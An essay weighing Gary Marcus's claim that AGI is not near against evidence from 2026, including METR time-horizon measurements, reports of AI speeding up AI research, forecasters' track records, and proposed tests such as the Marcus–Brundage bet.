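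Marcus cannot use the broad sense to claim he was right about the remedy and the narrow sense to argue that AGI is far away. If the broad sense counts, he was right about the remedy, but it already exists, so his fourth premise, that none is imminent, is false. If only the narrow sense counts, that premise may be true, but success with Python or Lean does not show that he was right.

He could consistently say that today's tool-using models are a crude first version and that a much closer combination has yet to be invented. If so, progress should stall in work that has no counterpart to a proof checker, such as management or patient care, until somebody invents it. If models with ordinary tools keep improving at that kind of work, this prediction is wrong.

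### Whether AI could find the missing idea

Even if AGI does require a new idea, AI systems might help researchers find it sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to this summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

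Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in fields where answers are easy to check.

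Research also takes computing power to run experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The METR report made Davidson much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some methods may also work only at a larger scale, so researchers could not discover them through small experiments.

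A sceptic can object that this reply is circular, because it relies on systems that are weak on unfamiliar problems to invent a fix for that weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. This is some evidence for the objection, because choosing a promising research direction probably has more in common with designing a test than with optimising code.

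On the other hand, data efficiency is easier to measure than the quality of a new test. A researcher can train two small models on the same limited data and see which one learns more. Benjamin Todd, who complained that Marcus kept listing failures after models had overcome them, similarly suggests in Todd (2026), *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, that finding better learning algorithms is probably a checkable task and could happen within a year. The proofs of 2026 show that AI can find new arguments when a reliable check exists, so this reply isn't hopelessly circular. But nobody yet knows whether success with small models would carry over to large ones.

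Marcus could also argue from how long the problem has lasted. He described it in 1998, and it remains unsolved 28 years later. If the present is a typical moment in the problem's lifetime, the chance of a solution within x years is x/(x + 28), which is about 15% for five years. But researchers have not worked on it at a steady pace. If the total amount of work doubles every two years, the next two years will bring as much work as all previous years combined. The same reasoning, applied to work instead of years, puts the chance of a solution in those two years at 50%. A method that gives such different answers is weak support for "none is imminent". A problem's age also doesn't rule out a solution soon, since the Riemann hypothesis had stood for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it.

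### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that models are getting better at long tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. This measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works.

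In the original paper, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is roughly five doublings in 20 months. In the simple model of a long task, where any uncorrected failure makes the whole task fail, this corresponds to about 32 times fewer such failures per hour of work. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but so large a gain would be hard to explain if developers were only patching published examples.

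A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If mistakes that ruin a task came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that took 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth.

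Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more trustworthy than the 27-hour figure.

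The choice of tasks matters more for the outlier argument. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most are self-contained and clearly specified so that a program can score the result. Those requirements exclude many of the unfamiliar situations that come up at work, such as a customer giving contradictory instructions. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its testers had as little background as a new hire. Agents also did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

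*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time-horizon estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

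These figures are some of the best evidence for the sceptics because they come from real work instead of a test, but they are hard to interpret. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from an index of general benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. He also discusses the objection that some of the real requests were impossible. If so, people would have failed on those requests too, and we would need a human success rate on the same work to know how far behind the models are.

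Software and mathematics are also where training with automatic checks works best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not be general. Todd replies in his December essay that models can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, although research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Models' progress on METR's hard-to-score tasks supports his view, but there are far fewer measurements of such tasks.

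Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. A doubling of time horizons is real, but without such a unit it cannot show that intelligence is growing exponentially. The same objection applies to claims that progress has hit a wall.

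### What forecasters expected and what happened

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Sceptics often cite the result, but the question was not about when AGI would arrive, and a respondent could have expected it within ten years through some new method. It is also unclear whether today's systems, with their heavy use of reinforcement learning and tools, count as scaled-up versions of what the respondents had in mind.

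Experts have been badly wrong about timing. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, which turned out to be 28 years too late. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

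Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd did too, having given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

These results mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters therefore did badly on test scores but well on the question closest to whether AI can do most human work. We would expect this pattern if unfamiliar and messy cases were holding AI back in ordinary jobs, although companies are also slow to adopt any new technology.

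Optimists have a poor record on dates too. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, and only the one that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Todd, however, judges company leaders to have been only slightly too optimistic. The two assessments differ partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was. He suggests that what company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

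Older predictions were even less accurate. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The archive collects only mistakes, so it can't show how often optimists are right, but it shows that confident experts can be wrong about AGI by decades.

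Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. In November, the figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast, although it was measured on METR's newer tasks.

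Informed people still disagree, though less than the public argument suggests. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI surpasses every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast AI 2027, puts the chance above 50%. But even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, when machines could do all human work. That is about 14 years away, and Marcus does not say in his essay whether he would count it as far off.

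### Which AGI, and by when

Weakness on outliers can be decisive under one definition of AGI and almost irrelevant under another. OpenAI's definition concerns most economically valuable work, so a system could meet it and still leave the oddest cases to people. But the system would have to complete long tasks reliably and learn how a particular workplace operates. The short horizons inside OpenAI and Google are a more serious obstacle to this kind of AGI than failures on riddles.

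Marcus's argument is strongest under his own definition of AGI, which requires human-level reliability, because a system needs a lower failure rate to complete longer tasks. Under Chollet's definition, which is about learning efficiency, the ARC-AGI-3 games are no longer evidence that AGI is distant. But the systems first needed an enormous amount of training, and it is unclear whether their ability carries over to tasks that are less tidy than games. Erdil's forecast is about full automation, which includes physical work, so it also requires capable robots.

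Someone who doesn't commit to a definition can always switch to a harder one. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, then, once AI achieves it, say that nobody ever doubted it could. The claim that there is "no general solution" can work the same way. Any system will fail on something, so if one failure is enough to show the problem remains, no amount of progress could refute the claim.

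Marcus has sometimes accepted a proper test, as in the bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Several of the tasks test unfamiliar cases, such as following the plot of a new film or mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours. But three others are to produce a Pulitzer-standard book, an Oscar-standard screenplay and a Nobel-standard discovery. Marcus would win if AI failed only those three, so his winning would not show that outliers were the obstacle.

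A better test of the outlier argument would specify a type of unfamiliar task, a human comparison group, a success rate and a date. For example, Marcus could predict that at the end of 2028 no AI agent will do a month of bookkeeping for a real small business with as few serious errors as a competent bookkeeper who is also new to that business. The agent could use any software but could not ask for more help than the person did. If an agent passed, his claim about that kind of work would be wrong, even if the agent still failed at riddles.

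Optimists should have to make equally definite predictions. "AGI is coming soon" is as hard to refute as "AGI is not near", because a forecaster can keep moving the date back each year. Patel names a date, 2030, and a standard, the best human experts in every field, so his prediction can be proved wrong. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Tests of both abilities will be informative about outliers if they use games released after the model's training ended and laundry the robot has never handled.
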